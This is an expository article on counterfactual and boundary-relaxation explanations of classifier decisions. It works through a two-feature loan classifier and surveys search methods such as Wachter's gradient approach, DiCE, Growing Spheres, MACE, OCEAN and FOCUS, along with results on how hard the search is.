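# Counterfactual and boundary-relaxation explanations of classifier decisions

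## Decision boundaries and the question a counterfactual answers

A classifier takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, whether to mark a message as spam, or which of several groups a photographed insect belongs to. Most classifiers are trained on past examples, and the resulting formula often has too many parts for anyone to follow it from case to decision. A counterfactual explanation describes the formula's behaviour rather than its parts, by naming a nearby case that would have received a different decision ("with $10,000 less debt, this loan would have gone through"). A boundary-relaxation explanation loosens the dividing line between decisions, either to make the line easier to search across or to let a short rule stand in for it. Both kinds treat the classifier as dividing the possible cases into regions, which are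 easiest to picture when a case has only two measurements.

### A loan classifier with two features

Each measured property of a case is a feature, and the full list of a case's feature values is the input. A formula turns the input into a number, called the score, and the classifier makes its decision by comparing the score with a cut-off, called the threshold. Martens and Provost point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014) that most classification algorithms work this way. With more than two classes, there is typically one score per class, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score.

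Take a lender whose classifier uses only income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, with income anywhere from 0 to 10 and debt from 0 to 5:

score = 0.8 × income − 1.2 × debt − 2

The lender approves when the score is at least 0. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $20,000 (income 4, debt 2) scores 3.2 − 2.4 − 2 = −1.2, so the lender refuses.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches decisions. Here it is the straight line where the score equals 0, or income = 2.5 + 1.5 × debt. It runs from an income of $25,000 with no debt to an income of $100,000 with $50,000 of debt. The classifier approves everything on the high-income side, which is 37.5% of the possible inputs by area. The weights 0.8 and 1.2 determine the line's slope, so changing the threshold moves the line without tilting it. For example, a more cautious lender could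 keep the formula but require a score of at least 0.4, which would raise the required income by $5,000 at every level of debt.

Real classifiers may have thousands of features, so their boundaries are surfaces in spaces with too many dimensions to draw. For a neural network, the surface usually bends. The definition still applies in these cases.

### Which approved application is nearest?

The applicant could reach the line with an income of $55,000, a debt of $10,000, or any number of combinations of changes to both. Which approved application is nearest depends on the choice of distance, which is a way of turning a difference in income and a difference in debt into a single number, and three reasonable choices give three different answers.

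| Distance | Nearest approved application | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes, in dollars | income 4, debt 1 | $10,000 less debt |
| Sum of the changes, each as a share of the feature's range | income 5.5, debt 2 | $15,000 more income |
| Straight-line (Euclidean) distance, in dollars | income about 4.46, debt about 1.31 | about $4,600 more income and $7,000 less debt |

Measured in dollars, the change in debt is smaller, because a dollar of debt moves the score one and a half times as far as a dollar of income. Measured as a share of each feature's range, the change in income is smaller, because $15,000 is 15% of the income range and $10,000 is 20% of the debt range. Straight-line distance penalises one big change more heavily than two smaller ones, so it spreads the change over both features. All three measures are defensible, but they reflect different views of what counts as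 a small change, and the lender cannot choose between them by inspecting the classifier.

The choice of distance also changes the counterfactual for a trained model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They then used three different distances to look for the nearest input with an exactly average prediction. For one above-average student, with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, squared straight-line distance produced a grade-point average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. (Grade-point averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in them added little to the distance.) Rescaling each feature by its spread in the data gave 3.5 and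 33.1. The third distance, which adds up the absolute changes after dividing each by the feature's typical deviation from its median, left the grade-point average at 3.7 and moved only the exam score, to 32.4.

### Why refused, and why not approved

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, separate two questions that a person might bring to a decision. "Why this decision?" asks for the factors that led to it. "Why not the other one?" asks how it could have come out differently. The loan applicant could get an answer to each:

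- Why this decision? "Your income of $40,000 adds 3.2 points, and someone with $20,000 of debt needs 4.4."
- Why not the other one? "With a debt of $10,000 instead of $20,000, you would have got the loan."

The first answer fully explains the decision, which is feasible only because the formula has three terms. The second omits most of the formula and gives the applicant something to aim for. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) stress this practical difference in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*. They point out that telling a loan applicant her credit score was too low does not tell her what to do next.

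Many philosophers would deny that the two questions were ever fully separate. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, Tim Miller reports the dominant view that every why-question is contrastive. It has the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when the speaker leaves Q unsaid. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P the fact and Q the foil. On this view, "Why was I refused?" already means "Why was I refused rather than approved?" Miller notes that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They hold that some why-questions are about a plain fact, with no foil, and that people ask these out of curiosity rather than surprise.

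A foil shortens the answer. Miller imagines a classifier that sorts arthropods by legs, eyes, wings and stingers. Six legs are enough to explain why it labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider. But a fly also has six legs, so if the foil is a fly, the explanation has to be the eyes (two for the beetle in Miller's simplified table, five for the fly). Miller also warns that writers use "counterfactual" in two senses, sometimes for the outcome that did not happen and sometimes for the hypothetical case in which the cause of the actual outcome was missing. In the loan example, the foil is the approval and the counterfactual is the altered application that would have obtained it.

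When a classifier has only two decisions, the foil "approved" just means "not refused". According to Lipton, as Miller reports him, answering "Why P rather than not-P?" amounts to listing all the causes of P. Lipton also finds it odd, in *Making a Difference*, that such questions work backwards, from a different outcome to what would have been different earlier. If the match had not lit, perhaps nobody struck it, or perhaps somebody struck it but it was damp. If the loan had been approved, perhaps the income was higher or the debt was lower. More than a third of all possible applications would fit this description. Choosing a distance gives the question an answer by replacing "approved" with one particular approved application. The explanation is then the difference between that application and the refused one.

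In one respect, classifier decisions are much easier to explain than the events philosophers discuss. To explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late effect of syphilis, Lipton looks for a cause present in Smith's history and absent from Jones's, such as untreated syphilis. But he remarks that Jones is only a stand-in for Smith himself in a nearby possible world where Smith stayed healthy, and nobody can observe that world. Anyone who can run a classifier can make the equivalent comparison by changing one number in the input and running it again.

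### Where the idea came from

The idea of "nearby possible worlds" comes from the philosophy of conditionals, especially the work of David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his 1973 account roughly as follows: "if A had been the case, C would have been" is true when the closest worlds in which A holds are also worlds in which C holds, and a world is close when it resembles the actual one. Robert Stalnaker and others developed similar accounts at about the same time. This account leaves open which resemblances count, and for how much. Lewis accepted the vagueness because he thought counterfactuals were vague in the same way. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that if Nixon had pressed a nuclear button, there would surely have been a war, yet a world where the wiring fails and no war follows is far more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Lewis answered in 1979 with a ranked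 list of what matters to similarity, but critics found counterexamples to that too. Anyone who picks a distance for the loan classifier faces the same problem, though it is milder because the features are few and the lender can at least write the weights down.

Computer scientists approached the problem looking for advice more than explanation. *Generalized Inverse Classification* (Lash, Lin and colleagues, 2016) defines inverse classification as "perturbing an instance in a meaningful way" so that it better fits a chosen class, and cites earlier work going back to Mannino and Koushik in 2000. Its method lowers the predicted risk as far as a fixed budget for change allows, whereas a minimal counterfactual makes the smallest change that produces a chosen decision. The paper also sorts features into those a person can change directly, those that shift as a consequence, and those that nobody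 can change. For one patient with a 55% predicted risk of cardiovascular disease, the method found 22 changes that together would bring the predicted risk below 30%. Lash and colleagues conceded that limiting the number of changes might help.

Martens and Provost used the same kind of search to explain classifier decisions. They wanted to know why a classifier had flagged a particular web page as unsuitable for advertising, and defined an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the class, where removing only some of them does not. For one page with adult content, the set had six words, including "welcome", which makes sense because such sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age. They deliberately did not address why a page had *not* been flagged, because the usual answer is that it lacked all of the countless word combinations that would have caused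 the classifier to flag it.

Wachter and colleagues made the method widely known. They argued that a counterfactual can help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without exposing the system's internal logic. Lawyers were then debating whether the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and much of the argument assumed that an explanation had to expose that logic. Their standard form names some variables and their actual values, gives other values for them, and states the score that would have resulted had everything else remained constant. They also framed the search for the closest such values as a minimisation problem that ordinary training software can solve. Verma and colleagues credit them with first proposing counterfactual explanations, which seems generous given the earlier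 work. Their influence is clear, though, and Guidotti observes in his survey, *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*, that researchers who propose a new method typically compare it with theirs.

### A statement about the classifier, not about the world

Wachter and colleagues model their explanations on the sentence "If q were false, S would not believe p", with the classifier in place of S. They give the example of a woman who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. The sentence "if he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" can be true, but it gives information only about her, not about Capricorns.

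The loan counterfactual also describes only the classifier's output, which is a score of exactly 0 for an income of 4 and a debt of 1. It doesn't imply that debt causes people to default, or that this applicant could pay off $10,000 without affecting their income. Wachter and colleagues give two reasons for leaving causes out. Counterfactuals can be used to check the lender's records for mistakes, and the debt figure may be wrong even when the income figure is right. Accurate causal models are also very hard to build and to explain to lay people. Guidotti, however, holds that counterfactuals are entirely plausible only if they respect the causal relations between features. Much of this disagreement seems to depend on how the counterfactual is used, since an applicant can check a credit file without considering causes but probably needs to consider them when planning next year's finances.

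A single counterfactual also describes only some of the factors a prediction depends on. "Cut the debt to $10,000" omits income, even though income affects the score too. In the law-school experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that, because counterfactuals are partial, this is not evidence that race was irrelevant to those predictions.

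### Six terms for judging an explanation

Guidotti points out that "smallest change" can mean changing few features or changing features only slightly. The field has separate terms for these two qualities and four others. Two of the six apply to rules, which are if-then statements whose conditions on features imply a decision.

- Validity is whether a proposed counterfactual really changes the classifier's decision or, over many inputs, the share that do.
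- Proximity is how close the counterfactual lies to the original input.
- Sparsity is how few features the counterfactual changes.
- Plausibility is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real data.
- Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule applies.
- Precision is the share of the inputs covered by a rule for which the classifier gives the decision the rule states.

The loan classifier shows that proximity and sparsity can conflict. By straight-line distance, the mixed change of $4,600 in income and $7,000 in debt is closer to the original input than the single change in debt, but it alters two features instead of one. Amgoud and Cooper also distinguish weak from strong validity. New values are weakly valid if they change the decision for the original input with everything else kept, and strongly valid if every input containing them gets a different decision. A debt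 of $10,000 is only weakly valid for this applicant, because someone with the same debt and an income of $30,000 still scores −0.8. Among single changes, only an income of $100,000 is strongly valid.

Rules involve a tension between coverage and precision. The rule "if income is below $25,000, refuse" is always right about this classifier, but if applications are spread evenly over the possible range, it covers only a quarter of them and excludes the applicant with $40,000. Raising the figure to $50,000 extends coverage to half of all applications, including this applicant's, but lowers precision to about 92%, because some people with incomes under $50,000 have so little debt that the lender approves them.

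## Searching for the nearest input that changes the decision

The refused loan applicant (income 4, debt 2) is 1.2 points short of approval. Each extra unit of income ($10,000) adds 0.8 points, and each unit of debt paid off adds 1.2. Because the boundary is a straight line, we can use these numbers to find the nearest approved application by hand once we choose how to measure distance.

When the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, paying off debt alone gives the smallest distance because it adds the most points per unit. The applicant needs 1.2 / 1.2 = 1 unit of it. Raising income alone would take 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 units, and any mixture of the two would take between 1 and 1.5 units.

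With Euclidean distance, the shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the two changes are in the same ratio as the weights, 0.8 to 1.2. If income rises by 0.8t and debt falls by 1.2t, the score rises by (0.8² + 1.2²)t = 2.08t. Setting this equal to 1.2 gives t ≈ 0.577. Income rises by 0.46 to 4.46, debt falls by 0.69 to 1.31, and the path length is √(0.46² + 0.69²) ≈ 0.83. A lender that counted only the larger of the two changes would get another answer. Income would rise by $6,000 and debt would fall by $6,000, since 0.6 × (0.8 + 1.2) = 1.2.

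Wachter and colleagues recommend, as a first choice, dividing each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation and summing the results, as they do in their law-school experiment. This deviation is the median distance between people's values for the feature and the feature's median. A few extreme values barely affect it, and dividing by it makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies a lot. If applications are spread evenly over the possible range, the deviation is 2.5 for income and 1.25 for debt. Raising income then adds a distance of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 and cutting debt adds 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, so the explanation recommends raising income. If other applicants' incomes were more alike, with a deviation below 1.875 ($18,750), it would recommend cutting debt instead, although nothing about this applicant or the classifier had changed.

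This calculation does not work when the boundary is nonlinear. Search procedures can be used instead, and they differ in how much information about the classifier they require and in what they guarantee about the result.

### Following the gradient

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces its error on known examples. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, to minimise

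λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the candidate counterfactual, f(x′) is its score, y′ is the desired score and d is the distance. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises moving away from x, and λ sets the weight of the first relative to the second. When λ is small, the loss is lowest close to x, where the score misses the target. The procedure therefore minimises the loss, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to y′.

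For the loan classifier with squared Euclidean distance and a target of 0, the best candidate has a score of −1.2 / (1 + 2.08λ). That is −0.39 for λ = 1, −0.055 for λ = 10 and −0.006 for λ = 100. The candidate gets ever closer to an income of 4.46 and a debt of 1.31 without arriving, and an applicant who matched it exactly would still be on the refused side. A careful implementation has to aim slightly past the boundary, or at least check the decision before reporting it. (When Wachter and colleagues asked what would give patients a diabetes risk score of 0.5, the counterfactuals they printed all scored 0.51.)

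On a bent boundary, the search can also stop at a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start from several random inputs, keep the best result, and suggest offering the other end points as alternative explanations. Restarting makes a poor result less likely, but it doesn't show how far the best one is from the true minimum.

Categorical features cause a different problem, because gradient-based search treats every feature as continuous. In the law-school experiment, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search twice, once with race held at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the closer counterfactual. The number of runs doubles with each additional yes-or-no feature, so 20 of them would need more than a million runs.

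*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) extended the method to produce several counterfactuals at once. Its system, DiCE, also changes the loss. During the search, DiCE gives each category a number between 0 and 1, and at the end it picks the category with the highest number for each feature.

A counterfactual only has to cross the threshold, so a loss that keeps pushing the predicted probability towards 1 produces a larger change than necessary. DiCE instead uses a margin loss, max(0, 1 − score), which falls to zero once the network's raw score reaches 1. The margin can still make the change larger than it needs to be. If we treat the loan score as a raw network score, use DiCE's published weights and assume evenly spread applications, a single counterfactual has an income of $67,500, although $55,000 is enough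 for approval. Penalising the gap to a probability of 1 would raise that income to about $77,000.

The other change rewards diversity. DiCE builds a table in which the entry for two counterfactuals a distance d apart is 1 / (1 + d), and calculates the table's determinant, which is zero when two counterfactuals are identical. With two counterfactuals, the determinant equals 1 − 1 / (1 + d)². In the loan example, "pay off $10,000" and "earn $15,000 more" are 2.5 units apart by the sum of absolute changes, so the determinant is 0.92. Replacing the second with an income of 4.3 and a debt of 1.2, which is also on the boundary but only 0.5 units from the first, lowers it to 0.56.

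Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on neural networks trained on four datasets, using 500 inputs and requesting up to ten counterfactuals for each. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct. Random restarts did much worse on the hardest dataset, which concerns bail decisions and has only one continuous feature, and mostly produced duplicates or failures when ten counterfactuals were requested. DiCE's counterfactuals were farther from the original input, as expected from a method that favors spreading them out.

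### Searching from the outside

Gradient search needs the classifier's formula, but an outside auditor may have only a web form that returns decisions. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduces an algorithm for this situation called Growing Spheres. It needs an input to explain and permission to query the classifier, but no training data.

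The algorithm draws random points in a small ball around the input. If any of them gets a different decision, it halves the radius until none does. It then works outwards through thin spherical shells, drawing a new batch of points in each, and stops at the first shell where a point gets a different decision. It keeps the closest such point. A second stage then reduces the number of changed features by resetting them to their original values, smallest change first, as long as the decision stays different.

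With shells 0.1 units thick, the first approved loan application would turn up between 0.8 and 0.9 units away, near an income of 4.46 and a debt of 1.31. The second stage tries to reset income, which is the smaller change. This would lower the score to −0.37, so the algorithm stops and reports both changes. Yet the cost that Laugel and colleagues set out to minimise is the Euclidean distance plus, in their experiments, one point per changed feature. By that measure the reported answer costs 0.83 + 2 = 2.83, while paying off $10,000 costs 1 + 1 = 2. The algorithm misses the cheaper answer because it can only undo changes, and this one requires undoing one change and enlarging the other. (Putting both features on the same scale, as Laugel and colleagues assume, alters the numbers but not the outcome.)

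Random directions also become a poor way to find a boundary as the number of features grows. In the loan example, about one direction in eight leads to an approval at a distance of 0.9. With 50 features and a flat boundary equally far away, fewer than one direction in a billion billion does. The sphere then has to grow well past the boundary before any sample lands on the other side.

The explanations can still be short. Laugel and colleagues applied Growing Spheres to a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether a news article would be widely shared. No article in the test set needed more than 17 changes, and 80% needed nine or fewer. An article headlined "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders" needed only two: more shares for the least popular article it referred to, and more popular keywords.

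Genetic algorithms use the results of earlier queries to choose later ones. A typical version keeps a population of candidate inputs and rates each by the classifier's decision and its distance from the original input. It discards the worst, then creates new candidates by mixing the survivors' feature values and altering a few at random. It needs no gradient, so it can change categorical features as easily as numerical ones. Mannino and Koushik used this approach for inverse classification in 2000. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) report in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that evolutionary methods, which include genetic algorithms, are common for tree-based models and the most popular choice for categorical features. They add that these methods usually return a counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

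### Exact search in tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether income is above 5, and returns the decision stored at the leaf where the path ends. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the votes of many trees. Most small changes to an input don't change the result of any test, so the score is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the thresholds. Because the gradient is zero wherever the score is flat, gradient search can't work unless the jumps are smoothed first, which is a form of boundary relaxation.

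Feature tweaking, a heuristic that Tolomei and colleagues published in 2017, works on one tree at a time. It finds a path in the tree that ends in the desired decision, changes the input just enough to follow that path, and checks whether the whole ensemble now gives that decision. Often it doesn't, because a change that gains one tree's vote can lose the votes of several others. Exact methods account for all the trees together.

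*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) turns the search into a series of yes-or-no questions. Its method, MACE, translates the classifier into a logical formula. Each path through a decision tree becomes a list of conditions. A ReLU, a neural-network unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, becomes a choice between two cases. For each question, MACE adds the condition that the distance from the original input is at most δ and passes the formula to a solver, which either finds an input that satisfies it or proves that none exists.

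MACE can then close in on the nearest counterfactual by repeatedly halving the interval that contains its distance. For the loan classifier, distance is the average change across the two features, each measured as a share of its range. MACE checks distances of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 and finds an approved application within each, but there is none within 0.0625. After ten checks, it has found an approved application at a distance of at most 0.0752 and proved that there is none within 0.0742. The true minimum is 0.075, at an income of 5.5. Gradient search and Growing Spheres don't provide this kind of proof.

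Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, use an integer program, which minimises a quantity subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. In their method, OCEAN, a variable for each level of each tree records whether the counterfactual goes left or right. Constraints ensure that a single set of feature values is consistent with all these branches and that the desired decision wins the vote. The lender could also require that age never falls or that sex stays fixed.

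The solver first lets the whole-number variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the distance to any real counterfactual. It then fixes the variables step by step and drops any branch of the search whose lower bound is greater than the distance to a counterfactual it has already found. Earlier integer programs needed far more variables. On a dataset of census incomes, with trees eight levels deep, one of them had about 3.2 million non-zero terms in its constraints, compared with about 128,000 for OCEAN.

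Parmentier and Vidal compared average running times on random forests of 100 trees, each at most five levels deep. The figures in brackets give the counterfactuals' distance as a multiple of the optimal distance, where this was more than 1.0.

| Dataset | Feature tweaking | MACE | Earlier integer program | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 3.0 s (15.9) | 20.6 s (1.1) | 28.4 s | 1.2 s |
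| Credit card default | 29.4 s (10.2) | 41.3 s (1.2) | 5.5 s | 1.3 s |
| Recidivism | 22.7 s (4.5) | 15.8 s | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| Online news | 10.1 s (31.7) | over 900 s | over 900 s | 3.0 s |
| Spam | none found | over 900 s | over 900 s | 2.7 s |

The heuristic was slower than the exact method on every dataset here, and its counterfactuals were much worse. MACE's small excess distance probably comes from its tolerance of 0.001, which matters when the nearest counterfactual is itself very close.

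OCEAN still solves a new problem for every applicant. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) do most of the computation in advance. They convert the ensemble into an equivalent set of non-overlapping boxes, each with a single decision. The nearest point in a box is easy to calculate, because each feature either lies within the box's limits or moves to the closer limit. To find the nearest box without checking all of them, they use a KD-tree, an index that groups nearby boxes and stores a larger box around each group.

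For example, suppose the lender switched to an ensemble that approves applications in four boxes:

- Box A: income 5 to 10, debt 0 to 2.
- Box B: income 3 to 5, debt 0 to 0.5.
- Box C: income 7 to 10, debt 2 to 3.
- Box D: income 9 to 10, debt 3 to 4.

The index groups A with B and C with D. The applicant, with income 4 and debt 2, lies on the edge of the larger box around A and B, so the distance to that group is 0. The search therefore checks that group first and finds box A at a distance of 1. The larger box around C and D is 3 units away, so neither C nor D can be closer than A, and the search stops without checking them. The answer, an income just above $50,000, is exactly optimal.

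Khouna and colleagues timed this method against OCEAN, again with 100 trees of depth five. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many explanations it takes before building the index saves time overall.

| Dataset | OCEAN, 1,000 explanations | Building the index | Index, 1,000 explanations | Index pays off after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1,143 s | 557 s | 45 s | 505 |
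| Recidivism | 619 s | 0.2 s | 1.4 s | 1 |
| Credit risk | 1,273 s | 0.9 s | 18 s | 1 |
| Diabetes | 42,983 s | 467 s | 32 s | 11 |
| Seeds | 5,069 s | 120 s | 8.5 s | 24 |

The index would benefit a lender with thousands of applicants, but it might not benefit a hospital that wants a handful of explanations from a large model. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble, and building the index took almost two hours for 1,000 deeper trees on the breast cancer data. A budgeted version stops after a million boxes and records which areas it has not divided up. If the nearest known box is closer than any of these areas, the answer is still guaranteed to be optimal. This version took three minutes on the same ensemble, and every counterfactual it returned in the tests had that guarantee.

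Heuristics performed unevenly in the same experiments. Feature tweaking found no valid counterfactual for between 41% and 93% of inputs, depending on the dataset. A version of DiCE that samples instead of following gradients failed on up to 17% of inputs, and the counterfactuals it did find were on average up to 4.8 times farther away than necessary. LIRE, which considers only boxes containing training examples, never failed and was usually faster than the index, but its counterfactuals were up to 3.4 times farther away than necessary.

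The fastest exact solver depends on how the trees vote. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compared MACE and OCEAN with two newer approaches on ten datasets. When each tree casts one whole vote, MaxSAT was fastest. It is a form of logic solving that satisfies all the strict conditions and breaks optional ones at the lowest total penalty. When trees contribute fractional scores, the logical formulas become much larger, and constraint programming was fastest. It repeatedly rules out feature values that cannot fit the remaining conditions. Its median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the datasets, against 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. These times include setting up the problem, so they are not comparable with the 2021 figures. Excluding set-up, constraint programming and OCEAN were about equally fast.

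### What makes the problem hard

All these exact methods can become extremely slow as models grow, and complexity theory suggests that no algorithm will fix this in general. A problem is usually called tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also yield fast solutions to a huge family of problems for which researchers have found none in decades of trying. Most experts believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

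Artelt and colleagues collected the known results for counterfactuals and added their own on approximation. Most of this work assumes yes-or-no features.

| Classifier | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Tractable |
| Monotonic classifier (raising a feature never lowers the output) | Tractable |
| Single decision tree | Tractable |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | Hard, but tractable for continuous features with Euclidean distance |
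| ReLU neural network | Hard |
| Graph neural network | Hard |
| Ensemble of trees, linear classifiers or ReLU networks | Hard |

The search is easier for a single tree than for an ensemble. One tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves, and a program can measure the distance to each. A hundred such trees have up to 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, and although most are contradictory, the program still has to work out which ones are not. The loan classifier's problem takes a few lines of arithmetic, but it becomes hard when several classifiers of the same kind vote. The problem is also hard for just one linear classifier if a neural network must also classify the counterfactual as plausible.

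Artelt and colleagues show that even approximate answers can be intractable to find for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for these models can guarantee a loss within any fixed factor of the minimum, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

The theorem, however, applies to Wachter's combined loss, not to distance alone. If an input has 30 yes-or-no features and distance is the number of features changed, every counterfactual is between 1 and 30 changes away, so any valid one is at most 30 times as far away as the nearest. The exponential gap can therefore only come from the other term in the loss, the penalty for missing the target. So in the worst case, the hard part is finding any input that produces the requested output. A lender rarely has this problem, because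 any approved application on file is already a valid counterfactual. LIRE never fails because it relies on the same fact.

Given these results, nobody should expect a fast heuristic to come with a general guarantee, but heuristics can still be useful. Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for a reasonably good counterfactual instead of the best one, and studying how heuristics perform on average. They also note that the theory barely covers continuous features, so it remains unclear how close gradient methods usually get. Parmentier and Vidal argue that optimal counterfactuals should gradually become a requirement. The running times support their view for tree ensembles of ordinary size. When an exact answer takes seconds, it is hard to defend telling one applicant to pay off $10,000 and another to pay off several times more than necessary.

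The timings don't extend to large neural networks, where a heuristic may be the only practical option. When OCEAN and the constraint-programming method run out of time on a large ensemble, both can still return the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the distance to any counterfactual. If that counterfactual is at distance 1.2 and the bound is 1.0, it requires at most 20% more change than necessary from the applicant.

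## Loosening the boundary so that it can be searched

*Semantic Explanations of Predictions* (Lécué and Wu, 2018) uses the phrase "relaxing the decision boundary" in passing, about classifiers made of short if-then rules, but does not define it. The phrase could refer to at least three operations. One replaces the classifier with a copy whose boundary is smoother or straighter. Another keeps the classifier but requires the counterfactual to clear the boundary by some margin. A third allows a rule a few exceptions so that it can be shorter or cover more cases. The first two change the search for a counterfactual and its result.

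### Smoothing a decision tree

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a small decision tree. The tree first splits on whether debt is above 1.5 ($15,000). The lender approves only incomes over 6 if debt is above that level, and incomes over 3 otherwise. The lender still refuses the applicant with income 4 and debt 2, and the nearest approved application has the same income and a debt of 1.5. Gradient search can't find it, because the tree's output is flat around the applicant.

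Lucic and Haned (2019) get around this in *FOCUS* by replacing every split with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 around the split's threshold. For "debt above 1.5" the curve is

1 / (1 + e^(−σ × (debt − 1.5)))

where σ sets the steepness. The original tree sends each input down one branch. The smooth copy sends it down both, in proportions that the curve determines, and averages the outputs of the leaves. A similar formula smooths the final vote of an ensemble.

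At a debt of 2 the original split gives exactly 1, with a slope of zero. The smooth version depends on the steepness:

| Steepness | Value at debt 2 | Slope at debt 2 | Slope at debt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.447 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.066 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

A steep curve approximates the split well, but it has almost no slope except close to the threshold, so it would give an applicant with a debt of $40,000 no usable direction. A gentle curve has a slope everywhere but approximates the split badly. With steepness 1, the smooth copy's approval value for our applicant starts at 0.35 and initially rises by 0.14 per $10,000 of extra income, about the same as for debt paid off, although in the real tree a raise to $50,000 makes no difference. The copy's boundary is also in the wrong place. At an income of $40,000 it lies at a debt of $10,000, so a search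 that used only the copy would lead the applicant to pay off $10,000 when $5,000 is enough.

FOCUS avoids the second error by using the original model's decision to determine when to stop. Its loss, like Wachter and colleagues', has a distance term. The other term is the smooth copy's probability for the old decision, which counts only while the original model still gives that decision. Once the original tree approves, at a debt of 1.5, this term vanishes and the distance term pulls the candidate back towards the applicant. FOCUS accepts only candidates that the original model decides differently, so the smooth copy can misdirect the search but can't produce a false counterfactual.

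Lucic and Haned tested FOCUS on single trees, random forests and boosted ensembles (in which each new tree concentrates on the earlier trees' mistakes). With four datasets and three distance measures, this gave 36 comparisons with feature tweaking, the heuristic that works on one tree at a time. FOCUS's counterfactuals were significantly closer on average in 20 comparisons and significantly farther in 8. On a boosted model of online shopping, with features scaled from 0 to 1, the average Euclidean distance was 0.028 for FOCUS and 0.126 for feature tweaking. On a random forest for wine quality, the average sum of absolute changes was 0.312 for FOCUS and 0.223 for feature tweaking, and FOCUS was closer for only 5% of the wines.

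The results for single trees give an idea of how much distance smoothing adds. Feature tweaking can try every leaf of a single tree, so its counterfactuals should be close to the nearest possible ones. By Euclidean distance, FOCUS's counterfactuals were 11% to 19% farther from the original input than feature tweaking's on three of the four datasets and about as far on the fourth.

FOCUS also found a valid counterfactual for every input in every experiment. This result is less impressive because Lucic and Haned chose the steepness and other settings for each experiment partly by whether they achieved this on the same data. On five of six models, FOCUS's counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs than those from DACE, an integer program. That comparison is also hard to interpret, because DACE is designed to avoid outliers as well as large changes, and the free version of its solver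 couldn't handle six other models.

Lucic and Haned also measured the smooth copies' fidelity, the share of inputs on which copy and original agree, and found that it ranged from 0.70 to 0.954. Steeper copies would have agreed with the originals almost everywhere. But the copies were tuned for short distances, which apparently favored less faithful copies because they were easier to search.

It is unclear whether smoothing is still worthwhile for trees. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), who introduced LIRE in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, say that sigmoid approximations are slow on large forests and often fail to find a counterfactual. However, they haven't shown this, because their tables don't include FOCUS. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, says more generally that gradient searches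 can miss a counterfactual that exists.

The tables do show how the alternatives perform on forests of 100 fully grown trees. OCEAN, the exact method, exceeded its 500-second limit on five of eight datasets, while LIRE took less than a second on all of them. On the spam data, however, OCEAN's counterfactuals were about eleven times closer than LIRE's. For forests too large for exact search, smoothing is an alternative to LIRE, but none of these studies compares the two directly.

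### Straightening the boundary near one input

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate a classifier, and a local surrogate imitates it only near one input. A local surrogate's boundary is usually a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two features. Its coefficients are the explanation, so errors in how it imitates the classifier become errors in the explanation. FOCUS, by contrast, uses its copy of the classifier only to find counterfactuals.

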